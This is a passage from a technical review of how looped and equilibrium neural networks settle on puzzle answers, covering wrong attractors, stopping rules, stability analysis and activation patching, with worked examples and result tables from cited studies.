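The average error over the test puzzles falls smoothly from pass to pass, but the error on an individual puzzle rarely does. It drops quickly to a fairly low level and stays there for many passes. Then it either falls to zero almost instantly or never reaches zero. The average is smooth because the final drop happens at different passes for different puzzles.

Ren and Liu plotted the state's path in the two directions in which it varied most, and sorted the runs by eye into four kinds:

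- *Trivial success:* the state reaches the solution within a few passes.
- *Non-trivial success:* it lingers in one place for many passes, then leaps to the solution.
- *Trivial failure:* it wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- *Non-trivial failure:* it settles at a fixed point that gives a wrong answer.

For one non-trivial success, they also started the model from many points on the plane of the plot. Runs that started on one side of a clear dividing line reached the correct answer in one or two passes. Runs that started on the other side went to a wrong answer and stayed there, either permanently or for a large and variable number of passes.

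Ren and Liu call both the right and wrong answers attractors, but the model is deterministic, so a state in the basin of a true attractor can never leave it. If a run stays near a wrong answer for a while and later reaches the right one, it must have been near something weaker, such as a saddle or the ghost of a fixed point. Only a run that never leaves a wrong answer is evidence of a spurious fixed point, and a step limit makes it impossible to tell whether a run would have left later.

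To find out what makes the wrong answers sticky, they counted rule violations in the decoded grid $\hat{y}$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d, u) - 1\big),$$

where $u$ runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is how often digit $d$ appears in $u$. The count is zero only for a legal grid. In their example, the wrong attractor lay in a shallow minimum of $\mathcal{E}$. On the straight line from there to the correct one, the count first rose slightly and then fell to zero.

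Sudoku has minima like this. If two digits that share a row and a box are swapped in a correct grid, the row and box still contain every digit once, but each of the two columns has a duplicate, so $\mathcal{E} = 2$. Correcting one of the two cells puts the same digit twice in the row, the box and one column, which raises $\mathcal{E}$ to 3. Then correcting the other lowers it to 0. A procedure that changed one cell at a time and accepted only improvements would be stuck at 2. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that the model minimises $\mathcal{E}$. A model that reduced conflicts in some other way could stop at the same grids.

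### What the fixes add

Besides adding easier training puzzles, Ren and Liu tried two ways of giving the model more attempts. One was to relabel the digits (turning every 1 into a 4, for example), have the model solve nine relabeled versions, and translate the answers back. The other was to run ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They then chose the answer by a vote among the runs that stopped within the step limit.

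| Attempts at each test puzzle | Original training | With easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled versions | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Relabelling gives the most consistent gain of the three, adding 18 to 21 points in every combination. The easier puzzles add 5 points to a single run but 15 points to a vote across ten checkpoints.

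These gains are consistent with the wrong-attractor account but don't confirm it. Relabelling changes the input and switching checkpoints changes the weights, so neither tests the effect of the starting state. Voting among checkpoints also raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1% on Maze-Hard, where wrong attractors were rare, so extra attempts also help with other kinds of failure.

### Guessing or searching

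Ren and Liu conclude that the model's behaviour resembles guessing more than reasoning. Most passes bring no visible progress, the solution appears suddenly, and extra attempts help a lot. In their view, the number of attempts should matter less to someone who reasons carefully.

A systematic search would produce much the same evidence. A conventional Sudoku program tries a digit, follows its consequences and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. While an early wrong digit is in place, much of the grid is wrong, and the error stays high through many useful steps. Once the program replaces that digit, the rest of the grid may follow quickly. A plot of its states would show it staying in one region and then jumping to another. Relabelling the digits would also help. If the program always tries low digits first, new labels change its search order, and one of ten orders may lead to the solution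 before time runs out.

The plots also leave out most of the state, which has over 40,000 numbers for a Sudoku grid. A state that circles in directions perpendicular to the plot would appear at rest. The error also misses changes in the state that don't alter the decoded answer, because it depends only on that answer. In the models that walked around a ring of nodes, probes could often read intermediate steps that the output layer did not show.

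Ren and Liu have good evidence that the visible answer doesn't improve steadily, but "guessing" is a stronger claim. Unlike independent guessing, a search would need a record of the options it has rejected. Researchers could look for such a record in the state during a plateau, and check whether erasing it makes the model try those options again.

### Getting out of a wrong basin

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, classified failures by measuring changes in the state instead of looking at projections. They let a Tiny Recursive Model, a simplified successor to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, run for a very large number of passes. Of the 4,320 Sudoku puzzles it still failed, 4,073 ended in irregular motion and only 239, about 6%, ended near a spurious fixed point. The share could differ in the Hierarchical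 Reasoning Model or in runs of ordinary length.

Shi and colleagues tested the robustness of 239 wrong answers by pushing each state in 16 random directions at each of seven strengths, the largest about as big as the state itself. After 64 more passes, every run still gave its original wrong answer, even though only 7% of the states had returned close to where they began after the largest pushes. The states that produce a wrong answer can therefore cover a much larger region than the neighbourhood of one fixed point.

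Noise looks more useful in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026), which adds random noise at every step, runs the model many times and chooses an answer using the model's own estimate of whether each one is correct. On one puzzle that the model failed without noise, 8 of 100 noisy runs found the solution. The method raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme and, with 100 runs, from 80.0% to 94.6% on a mixed set of pencil puzzles. One long run without noise, using the same amount of computation, raised accuracy on the pencil puzzles only from 81.2% to 83.4%.

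Timing may explain much of the difference. Sghaier and colleagues added noise from the first step, whereas Shi and colleagues pushed states that had already failed. When Shi and colleagues applied noise at different points in failing runs, the success rate fell sharply after only two steps. Some of the successful noisy runs may therefore have avoided the wrong basin rather than escaped it.

Changing the input can remove the wrong attractor. Shi and colleagues write a tentative digit into an empty cell of the puzzle, restart the model and see whether its answer agrees with that digit and the original clues. They keep the most promising attempts and add further digits. If this fails, they try equivalent versions of the puzzle, as Ren and Liu did. This explicit search, built around the network, raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 86.0% to 99.7% without a program to check the answers.

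In one example, the state at a wrong answer changed by less than a millionth of its size per pass. Adding a tentative digit to the input made the same state change by 22.5% on the next pass, and the run then reached the correct solution. The tanh unit loses its lower stable point in a similar way when $x$ rises above 0.53. Shi and colleagues proved, with computer-assisted calculations, that wrong attractors can disappear like this in small models trained on 4 × 4 Sudoku. They varied the input continuously, whereas adding a digit changes it in one jump. In some cases the new input helped only if the model also restarted, so the starting state still mattered.

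### Fractal borders and almost-correct answers

Even when nearly every starting state leads to the correct answer, the number of passes needed can vary greatly. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) took a 200 × 200 grid of starting states spanned by two random directions and counted the passes from each until the decoded answer stopped changing. On hard puzzles, fast and slow starts formed fractal patterns, so a tiny change in the starting state could greatly lengthen a run. These patterns appeared in several architectures and in tasks such as Sudoku, mazes and arithmetic.

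These maps show when a run settles but reveal little about whether its answer is right. Lai and colleagues left out any slice in which fewer than 90% of starts reached the model's final solution. They also found that in some models the detail fades under magnification, so the pattern is not a fractal at every scale. The patterns were more complex when runs took longer, but part of that link may be automatic, since settling times can't vary much if every run ends after two or three passes.

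The proposed cause also fits the plateaus. Slow runs passed close to saddles, and the states there decoded to almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with repeated digits or a maze path into a dead end. A saddle attracts the state and then repels it, which would produce a long plateau and then a sudden jump.

Lai and colleagues saw such saddles form while training a small looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, modulo 3. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong ones lost stability and became saddles, and accuracy rose abruptly. Small disturbances grew only in the unknowns that required several steps of elimination, not in those that simple substitution could solve. This pattern would be unlikely if the model were only guessing.

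### Training for a single destination

If networks fail because they settle into wrong basins, one response is to train them to be path independent, meaning that they reach the same stable state from every start. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) also uses the term for networks that end in the same cycle from every start.

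The "asymptotic alignment" score measures whether the direction of a network's final state depends on its starting state. The network first settles on each input from its usual starting state. It then runs again on each input, starting from the state it reached for a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states for each input, so 1 means that both runs always ended in the same direction.

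The tanh unit shows how the score works. Started at 0, the unit settles at 0.97 for the input 0.2 and at −0.97 for the input −0.2. If each input instead starts from the other's settled state, the unit settles at −0.93 for 0.2 and at 0.93 for −0.2. Both signs flip, so the score is −1. For the inputs 0.6 and −0.6, swapping the starting states doesn't change where the unit settles, so the score is 1.

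Anil and colleagues found that models with high path-independence scores generally became more accurate when they ran for more passes than in training, while those with low scores got worse. To test whether the link was causal, they trained models to report whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits was odd or even. Training with random starting states or a random number of solver steps raised path independence and improved performance on strings longer than those in training. Penalising path independence had the opposite effect. Each intervention could also have changed the models in other ways. The hypothesis applies only to models that already do well on their training task, since a network can be perfectly path independent and always settle on the same wrong answer.

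Training only encourages path independence, whereas Winston and Kolter's monotone equilibrium models (2020) guarantee it. They restrict the weights so that every input has exactly one fixed point and a suitable iteration converges to it. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, give a small example with two numbers in the state:

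$$s \;\mapsto\; \text{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} s + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} x\right), \qquad y = s_1 - s_2.$$

The network assigns an input to class 1 if $y$ is positive. For $x = (0.2, 0.5)$, the state goes from (0, 0) to (0.07, 0.03), then (0.102, 0.052), and settles at about (0.123, 0.085), which gives $y \approx 0.038$.

Because the network has only one fixed point, one can prove what it does for a whole range of inputs without considering different starting states. Near this input both units are positive, so the equation is linear and its solution is $y = (x_1 - 0.2\,x_2)/2.6$. If each input number changes by at most 0.05, $y$ stays between 0.015 and 0.062, so the class can't change. Such a simple calculation is not possible for larger networks, so Müller and colleagues built Craft, a program that computes a region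 certain to contain every possible fixed point for a range of inputs. Craft can ignore the states the network passes through before it settles, which makes the bounds tighter.

A single fixed point rules out competition between right and wrong attractors, but the one that remains can still be wrong. Anil and colleagues also say it is unclear whether guaranteeing convergence limits what a network can compute. Results with other models that aim for fixed points suggest caution:

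- Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, retrained two such models on the usual 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. At their best they reached 71.1% and 73.6%, compared with 88.3% for a Tiny Recursive Model. Published scores for both are above 94%, but with more training puzzles or about 100 times as much computation per test puzzle.
- *Solve the Loop* (2026) replaces the Tiny Recursive Model's passes with a solver that looks for the fixed point. When Shi and colleagues tested it on Maze-Hard without an answer checker, it scored 53.6%, against 91.6% for the original.

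### Equilibrium Reasoners

Huang and colleagues do not require a single fixed point. They try to make correct attractors easier to reach by training from random starting states and adding a little noise at each step. They built their model up from an ordinary feedforward network, which makes it possible to see where the gains come from. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above:

| Change | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
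|---|---|
| 42 different blocks, each used once | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks, looped 21 times | 32.6% |
| 16 times the depth, with weight updates along the run | 74.7% |
| Two states that update at different rates | 76.5% |
| Learned stopping during training | 84.8% |
| Random starting states during training | 86.0% |
| Noise during training | 86.4% |
| Four times as many passes at test time | 93.0% |
| 128 starting states at test time | 99.8% |

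The feedforward network got 94% of its training puzzles right, so its problem was generalisation. Most of the improvement came from looping and from the way Huang and colleagues trained the loop. The two changes meant to shape the attractors added only 1.6 points here, though they raised accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes with a unique solution. On a smaller Sudoku set, they also let the model reach 93% with about a quarter of the passes it needed without them.

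The benefit may not carry over to other puzzles. Shi and colleagues, a competing group, trained Equilibrium Reasoners on Tapa and Heyawake, two puzzles about shading cells. Even with an answer checker, the models solved only 27% of the Tapa puzzles and 32% of the Heyawake puzzles, while a standard Tiny Recursive Model solved 73% and 86%. Different settings might have narrowed the gap.

Running the model 128 times per puzzle also requires a way to choose among the answers. Huang and colleagues pick the run with the smallest residual. After their changes to training, this worked at least as well as a majority vote. In an ordinary Tiny Recursive Model it could do worse than the vote, because a run that has settled at a wrong attractor also has a small residual.

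## Telling whether a network has finished

A network can "finish" in four ways that don't always happen together: its output stops changing, its state stops changing, its state becomes stable against disturbance, or its answer becomes correct. Equilibrium Reasoners picks the run with the smallest residual, which assumes that a state at rest holds a correct answer.

If the output of the tanh unit $z \mapsto \tanh(2z + x)$ is the sign of $z$, the output can stop changing before the state does, and a state at rest can be unstable or wrong. With $x = 0$ and a start at 0.1, the output is "positive" from the beginning, although the state needs about seven passes to settle. At exactly 0 the state is at rest but unstable, and at the spurious fixed point for $x = 0.2$ it is stable but wrong. If the 2 becomes −2, with $x = 0$ and a start at 0.1 again, the state never settles, but an output layer that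 used only the size of $z$ would soon give the same answer on every pass.

### Hard Sudokus run for 512 passes

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines these properties in Tiny Recursive Models. The researchers tested two models on 1,000 puzzles from a list of very hard Sudokus collected by members of a players' forum. One model used attention, and the other replaced it with a simpler mixing network (an MLP). Both normally stop after 16 passes, but the researchers let them continue to 512 with the same weights.

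| | Attention model | MLP model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within 16 passes | 59.2% | 74.4% |
| Solved within 512 passes | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Failures at pass 16 that the model solved later | 283 of 408 | 175 of 256 |
| Median solving pass for those puzzles | 62 | 43 |

More than two thirds of the failures at the usual limit were unfinished runs. These figures count a puzzle as solved from the first pass that gives the correct grid, even if the model later changes it to an incorrect one. This makes little difference here, because the attention model temporarily lost only 16 of its 875 solutions and recovered them all by pass 512, and the MLP model lost none. A second attention model, trained separately, later solved only 43% of the puzzles it had failed at pass 16, so the share of unfinished runs varies between models.

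The state has a high-level and a low-level part. For each part, Krishna and colleagues measured how far it moved per pass, relative to its length:

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\lVert z(t) - z(t-1)\rVert}{\lVert z(t-1)\rVert}.$$

At pass 16 of the attention model, the low-level part was typically changing by 76% per pass on puzzles that the model would solve later, and by 2.5% on puzzles it had already solved. In the late runs, the high-level part changed by 24% on the pass before the model first reached the solution, by 88% on the solving pass, and by much less after that. In 99.3% of these runs, the solving pass changed the high-level part more than any earlier pass did. Many earlier passes also changed the decoded grid but moved the high-level part much less, so a new grid isn't enough to explain the jump.

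### Stable in the direction of travel

To find out whether finished states are stable, Krishna and colleagues computed two numbers from the Jacobian $J$ at 750 states of each model. One is the gain along the direction of travel. If $d$ is the direction of the next step, scaled to length 1, then

$$d = \frac{z(t+1) - z(t)}{\lVert z(t+1) - z(t)\rVert}, \qquad \gamma = \lVert J d\rVert.$$

The other is the worst-case gain, the most that one pass can enlarge a small push in any direction:

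$$\sigma_{\max} = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \lVert J v\rVert.$$

The update map is contracting near a state only if $\sigma_{\max}$ is below 1 there. The medians for the attention model were:

| Puzzles | Pass | Gain along travel | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by pass 16 | 16 | 0.83 | 25.7 |
| Solved later | 16 | 2.28 | 392 |
| Never solved | 16 | 3.44 | 529 |
| Solved by pass 16 | 512 | 0.25 | 26.8 |
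| Solved later | 512 | 0.31 | 26.9 |
| Never solved | 512 | 2.09 | 317 |

In a finished state, one pass shrinks a push along the path to about a quarter or a third of its size, but it amplifies a push in the worst direction about 27-fold. The worst-case gain was above 1 at every tested state in both models.

Buehlmaier's matrix, whose eigenvalues are both 0.9, shows how a state can be stable under these conditions. Its worst-case gain is 5.2:

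$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A run that settles under this matrix ends up moving along the first axis, where the gain is 0.9. A push of size 1 along the second axis grows to 5.1 after one pass and about 19 after ten, and takes 55 passes to fall below its original size. The matrix is stable because small pushes eventually die out, but it is not a contraction, which would require every push to shrink on every pass.

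Krishna and colleagues tested this by actually pushing the state by one ten-thousandth of its length. In finished states of the attention model, a push in the worst direction grew 24-fold in one pass but had shrunk to a tenth of its original size after 16. In the MLP model, it grew 6.6-fold in one pass and was typically still 1.9 times its original size after 16. The matrix shows that 16 passes may be too few to tell slow decay from lasting growth, so the MLP result does not establish whether those states are stable in every direction. In unfinished states, even a push in a random direction grew until it was comparable in size to the state.

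These pushes are better evidence of stability than the gain $\gamma$ along the direction of travel. Each step is approximately $J$ times the one before it, so $\gamma$ is roughly the length of a step divided by the length of the previous step. If the steps are shrinking, $\gamma$ will therefore be below 1 almost automatically.

### Why these failures keep moving

Ren and Liu described runs of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model that settled on wrong answers. In the present study, the network's state was still changing at pass 512 on most of the unsolved puzzles. The two studies differ in their models, puzzles and number of passes.

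The extra passes don't explain the difference. Ren and Liu stopped at pass 16, and by then the low-level state was already changing by 54–76% per pass on failed puzzles in all three Tiny Recursive Models that Krishna and colleagues tested. With more passes, though, some Hierarchical Reasoning Model runs that looked trapped at pass 16 might have escaped.

The choice of puzzles is also an unlikely explanation. Both sets came from Sudoku-Extreme, though Krishna and colleagues used only one of its sources. Shi and colleagues studied a larger set of failures in a Tiny Recursive Model, and about 94% of those also ended in irregular motion. The unsolved puzzles were not unusually hard either. Difficulty ratings in the dataset are based on how often a conventional solver has to backtrack, and the median rating was 20 for puzzles the attention model never solved, compared with 27 for those it solved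 within 16 passes.

The model is therefore the most likely explanation, although the methods also differed. Ren and Liu sorted two-dimensional plots by eye, while Krishna and colleagues measured the whole state. Before a late solution, the high-level part moved much less per pass than the low-level part, so a plot dominated by the high-level part would show less movement than the full state. Running the Hierarchical Reasoning Model for 512 passes and measuring its whole state would help separate the two explanations.

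Some of the Tiny Recursive Model's failures may still be wrong answers that it has settled on. The medians don't show this, but at pass 512, 30% of the states from puzzles it never solved had a gain below 1 along their direction of travel.

Extra steps also seem to matter less on other tasks. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 400 tasks that require inferring a rule from a few example grids. It solved 38.25% after one step and 40.5% after four steps, the number used in training, and had not improved further by step six. Six steps are too few to rule out late solutions like those on Sudoku, but most of the tasks this model solved needed only one.

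### When length and direction disagree

Whether a state seems to have settled can depend on how one measures its movement. Suppose the state on pass $t$ is $(t, 1)$. It moves by exactly 1 on every pass, so it never seems to settle if one measures step size. But the cosine similarity between its states on passes 10 and 11 is 0.99996, so by that measure it seems to have settled. Cosine similarity is the better guide if the output layer rescales the state, as in Viakhirev and colleagues' models, but it is misleading if the state's length affects the answer.

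Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, withdrew a finding because of this problem. Lam-Muir trained a 30-million-parameter looped transformer on 2,000 invented facts and asked it questions that required chaining together up to ten of them. The correct answer typically became the model's top choice after one pass for a single fact and after four passes for a chain of ten. The state changed least around the pass on which the answer appeared, and Lam-Muir first took this to mean that the computation subsided when the model reached its answer.

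In fact, the state was shortest on that pass and then grew steadily, and the step size had followed its length. Lam-Muir compared average movement after the answer appeared with movement before it, using three measures:

| Measure of movement | After ÷ before |
|---|---|
| Raw step size | 2.00 |
| Step size relative to the state's length | 0.40 |
| Change of direction (1 − cosine) | 0.06 |

After the network reaches the answer, the state moves twice as much by the first measure but has almost stopped by the last. About 96% of this later movement, measured in squared length, only changed the state's length, which had practically no effect on the output because the output layer rescales the state. The state turned by about 53° on the pass that produced the answer, and eight passes later it was turning by only 1.2° per pass.

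This single-author study tested one small model on one kind of task, and its two training runs shared a random seed. Lam-Muir also reports that the sudden turn, measured in the output layer's rescaled coordinates, narrowly missed a threshold set in advance. The later freeze in direction, which is the result that matters most here, appeared in both sets of coordinates.

A state can also move a long way over many passes even when the cosine similarity between successive states is high. A similarity of 0.999 corresponds to a turn of about 2.6° per pass, and 35 such turns in the same plane make a right angle. It therefore helps to compare each state with a much later one as well as with its neighbour. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found Ouro's drift by comparing distant states.

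### Stopping when the residual is small

Some models use the residual to decide when to stop. In the Attractor Models of *Solve the Loop*, an ordinary transformer proposes an output vector $y_0$ and a smaller network $f$ refines it. A solver stops when

$$\frac{\lVert f(y, y_0) - y\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert} < \varepsilon$$

or when it reaches a step limit. In a 60-million-parameter language model that received the proposal again at every step, 99.7% of tokens met this condition. When the proposal served only as the starting state, just 12.4% did, and perplexity rose from 34 to 52.

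Designs that settled more often therefore made better predictions, but that doesn't make settling a sign that a particular prediction is right. Nearly all the model's states had settled, yet its perplexity was 34, which means it was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

The number of steps can be just as uninformative. In larger Attractor Models, with up to 770 million parameters, training moved the first proposal so close to the fixed point that decoding it without any refinement worked nearly as well. A short run shows that the first network's proposal was already close to the fixed point, whether or not the text was easy to predict.

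*Fixed-Point Reasoners* uses a similar rule for puzzles. The model stops when the largest entry of $f(z,x) - z$ is less than a tenth of the largest entry of $f(z,x)$. It also damps its steps, and makes them smaller when the residual stops improving. Damping shrinks the movement without bringing the state closer to a fixed point, so the rule has to use the full distance to $f(z,x)$. At a damping factor of 0.01, the state moves only a hundredth of that distance. The solver also stops if its steps become too small or it reaches a limit, so a run can end without meeting the threshold.

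On Sudoku, accuracy levelled off at about the same depth as the residual. Puzzles with more empty cells took longer, and the hardest had not stopped after the equivalent of 10,000 layers. These results are averages over groups of puzzles, so they support using the residual to set a compute budget more than using it to test a single answer.

### Learned stopping rules

A model can instead learn when to stop. A small network called a gate looks at the state after each pass and gives a probability $e_t$ of stopping there. The probability that the run ends at pass $t$ is then

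$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - e_j),$$

with any remaining probability assigned to the last pass. During training, $q_t$ also determines how much the error at each pass counts. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that the gate therefore shapes the states it is supposed to judge.

To separate the two roles, they trained one looped transformer with a gate and another with fixed weights on the errors, which favoured early passes. The task was arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and the models could use up to six passes. They applied simple stopping rules to the second model after training:

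| Model and stopping rule | Average passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no early stopping | 6.00 | 100.0% |
| Fixed weights, confidence in the top answer | 1.26 | 100.0% |
| Fixed weights, change in predicted probabilities | 2.32 | 99.9% |
| Fixed weights, movement of the state | 5.80 | 99.5% |
| Gate, no early stopping | 6.00 | 76.1% |
| Gate, learned stopping | 1.59 | 75.4% |

The output was usually ready after little more than one pass, but the state kept changing for nearly all six passes. Measuring that change took so long that using the stopping rule was slower than running all six passes.

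The gate's model reached only 76.1% even with all six passes, so the gate's timing was not the main problem. Popescu and colleagues then froze both kinds of model and trained new gates on their states. The new gates worked well on the fixed-weight model but were no better than the original gate on the jointly trained one. Joint training had apparently produced worse intermediate states.

The evidence against gates is weaker for Ouro, which has a learned gate. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of 12 combinations of model and benchmark and used fewer passes in seven, but it did both in only three. Many of the differences were small, and each came from a single run.

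A learned stopping rule can also end a run that would have reached the right answer. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* describes a task in which models combine 128 rearrangements of five objects in order, after training on at most 32. On one version, a Tiny Recursive Model with an added convolution layer was right 91.4% of the time when it used all its passes, but only 65.3% when its learned rule decided when to stop. The fixed-point model, which uses its residual to decide when to stop, scored 98.1%. On a second version, the learned rule lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, but in most training runs the model never learned to stop early.

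### Stopping and being right

A large residual is a fairly good sign that a Tiny Recursive Model hasn't solved a Sudoku. At pass 16, the low-level state in Krishna and colleagues' attention model typically moved 30 times as much on failed puzzles as on solved ones. If about 6% of that model's failures ended near a spurious fixed point, as in Shi and colleagues' study, it would settle at a wrong answer on about seven of the 125 puzzles it never solved. It solved the other 875, so a small residual would mean a correct answer about 99% of the time. A small residual would be much less reliable if the model had more wrong attractors, or on a task where it got fewer answers right.

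Stopping time is a weaker signal, partly because it depends on how the model was trained. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* defines the settling time at position $i$ as the first pass after which the decoded answer there never changes again:

$$\tau_i = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i(t) = \hat{y}_i(T) \text{ for all } t \ge k\}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_i(t)$ is the answer on pass $t$ and $T$ is the last pass. Computing this measure requires the whole run, so it can't be used to decide when a model should stop. The paper measured it on tasks where the model outputs the running result of a list of operations. Models trained with two passes per item solved about half an item per pass, while those trained with one pass for every four items solved about four. A list of 32 items would take the first kind of model about 64 passes and the second about eight.

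The link between stopping time and difficulty also depends on how you define difficulty. Fixed-point models took longer on Sudokus with more empty cells, but Krishna and colleagues found that the models, if anything, solved puzzles slightly sooner when a conventional solver had to backtrack more on them.

Running extra passes as a precaution can lower accuracy. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, one group of models got 97% of positions right after 16 passes but only 78% after 48. On running sums modulo 60, accuracy fell from 75% after eight passes to 5% after 48. Another group needed more passes, and its accuracy rose from 51% after 16 to 99% after 32.

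For Sudoku, checking the grid against the rules is simpler than any of these tests. Krishna and colleagues examined 469 failures of their second attention model at pass 16, and every one was a complete grid that broke a rule. Mazes need a similar check because the benchmark marks some valid routes as wrong when they differ from the reference path.

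## Testing causes in a network that corrects its own state

Activation patching is the usual test of what in a network's state produced its answer. The experimenter replaces an activation and checks whether the answer changes. In an ordinary transformer, an activation patched at layer 12 passes to layers with different weights, and none of them recomputes it. In a settling network, the next pass applies the same rule that produced the original state, often to the same input, so it may rebuild what the experimenter replaced. If the answer stays the same, the activation may not have mattered, or later passes may have restored it.

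### One-off and held changes

Suppose a network has settled at $z^*$ and an experimenter adds a small vector $d$ to the state once. Each pass multiplies this displacement by $J$, so after $k$ passes it is about

$$J^k d.$$

If the spectral radius of $J$ is below 1, the displacement dies out and the final state keeps no trace of the patch.

Now suppose the experimenter adds $d$ after every pass. When the network settles again, its displacement $\delta$ must reproduce itself: a pass turns it into $J\delta$, and the experimenter adds $d$. So $\delta = J\delta + d$, which gives

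$$\delta = (I - J)^{-1} d = d + Jd + J^2 d + \cdots$$

The first term is the direct effect of the latest addition, and the others are what remains of earlier ones. (The series requires a spectral radius below 1.)

The update map $z \mapsto 0.9z + x$ shows how far the two cases diverge. The table compares raising the state by 1 once, before the first pass, with raising $x$ by 1 on every pass:

| Passes completed | Effect of one-off change | Effect of held change |
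|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 5.70 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 9.02 |
| Fixed point | 0 | 10 |

A stronger correction shrinks both effects. At the stable point of the tanh unit with $x = 0$, $J$ is about 0.17. The effect of a one-off patch there falls to 3% of its initial size in two passes, and the effect of a held patch builds up to only 1.2 times its direct effect.

When the state has several numbers, the effect of a held change can build up much more than expected from the eigenvalues. Both eigenvalues of Buehlmaier's two-by-two matrix are 0.9, but a held unit push on the state's second number eventually shifts the first by 500.

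These formulas are exact if the update map is linear in the state. Kawaguchi (2021), in *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning*, analyses an equilibrium model of this kind,

$$z \mapsto \gamma S z + \phi(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and every column of the positive matrix $S$ sums to 1. The model always settles, whatever weights it learns, which Kawaguchi notes is not guaranteed for equilibrium models in general. If $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to any entry once raises the sum of the state by 0.43 eight passes later, and holding the addition raises the sum by 10 in the end. These are the same figures as in the one-number example, however many entries the state has.

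### Changes that cross a border

The tanh unit, $z \mapsto \tanh(2z + x)$, is nonlinear. With $x = 0$ it has two basins of attraction, and a patch has a lasting effect only if it moves the state from one to the other. If a patch moves the state from +0.96 to +0.3, the unit recovers fully, even though the patch removed about two thirds of the only number the unit carries from pass to pass. If a patch moves the state to −0.1, the unit settles at −0.96 and the answer flips.

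A held change also has a threshold. Lowering $x$ slightly moves the positive fixed point slightly, but once $x$ falls below about −0.53, that point no longer exists and every run ends at a negative value. With $x$ held at −0.6, the state is still at 0.57 after eight passes and first becomes negative on the twelfth. If the experimenter restores $x = 0$ after eleven passes, the state returns to +0.96, but if they restore it after twelve, the state goes to −0.96 and stays there.

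Researchers often average patching effects over many prompts, which can hide these jumps. An average effect of 30% could mean that every answer became somewhat less certain, or that 30% of the runs crossed into another basin and the rest recovered completely.

### Exact gradients and the jumps they miss

For very small held changes, no patching is necessary. The method that Bai and colleagues used to train equilibrium models, called implicit differentiation, also gives attributions, which measure how much each input, weight or activation affects the output. Let $g$ be the gradient of some output score, such as the score of one answer, with respect to the settled state. First solve

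$$u^\top = g^\top + u^\top J$$

for the vector $u$. The score then changes by approximately

- $u^\top d$ for a held addition $d$ to the state
- $u^\top J_x\,\Delta x$ for a change in the input
- $u^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,\Delta\theta$ for a change in the weights $\theta$.

One solution for $u$ is therefore enough to calculate the effect of any small change. In the example $z \mapsto 0.9z + x$, if the score is the state itself, then $g = 1$ and $u = 10$, which matches the effect of a held unit change.

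The calculation needs only the fixed point, the input and the update map, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps, and it gives the same result whichever solver found the fixed point. Most of the computation goes into solving for $u$. The Jacobian of a large model is too large to store, but one backward pass through the update map computes $u^\top J$ without building the full matrix. In the example, repeating that calculation from $u = 0$ gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. After eight repetitions $u$ is only 5.7, so stopping there would understate the attribution by 43%. Bai and colleagues also use Broyden's method for this equation to solve it in fewer steps.

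The gradient is exact only at a true fixed point and only for tiny changes. In the tanh unit at $x = 0$, the gradient is 0.10, so lowering $x$ by 0.6 should lower the state by 0.06. The state actually falls by 1.95, from 0.96 to −0.99. Closer to the threshold, at $x = -0.5$, the gradient rises to 1.25, so a growing gradient can be a sign that a jump is near. Adding up gradients along the whole path from 0 to −0.6 gives a total fall of only about 0.25, because the jump itself has no gradient.

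### Removing a shared weight

Deleting an attention head from a looped transformer removes its contribution on every pass, so the change is held throughout settling. The size of the change varies from pass to pass because what the head would have contributed depends on the network's changing state.

Suppose a network updates its state by $z \mapsto 0.9z + x$ with $x = 1$, and two components supply the feedback, one with weight 0.5 and the other with weight 0.4. The state settles at 10, where the second component contributes 4. Blocking that component's output for a single pass lowers the state to 6, but it recovers to 8.3 after eight more passes. Deleting the component's weight changes the update to $z \mapsto 0.5z + 1$, which settles at 2, so the permanent loss is 8, twice the component's direct contribution.

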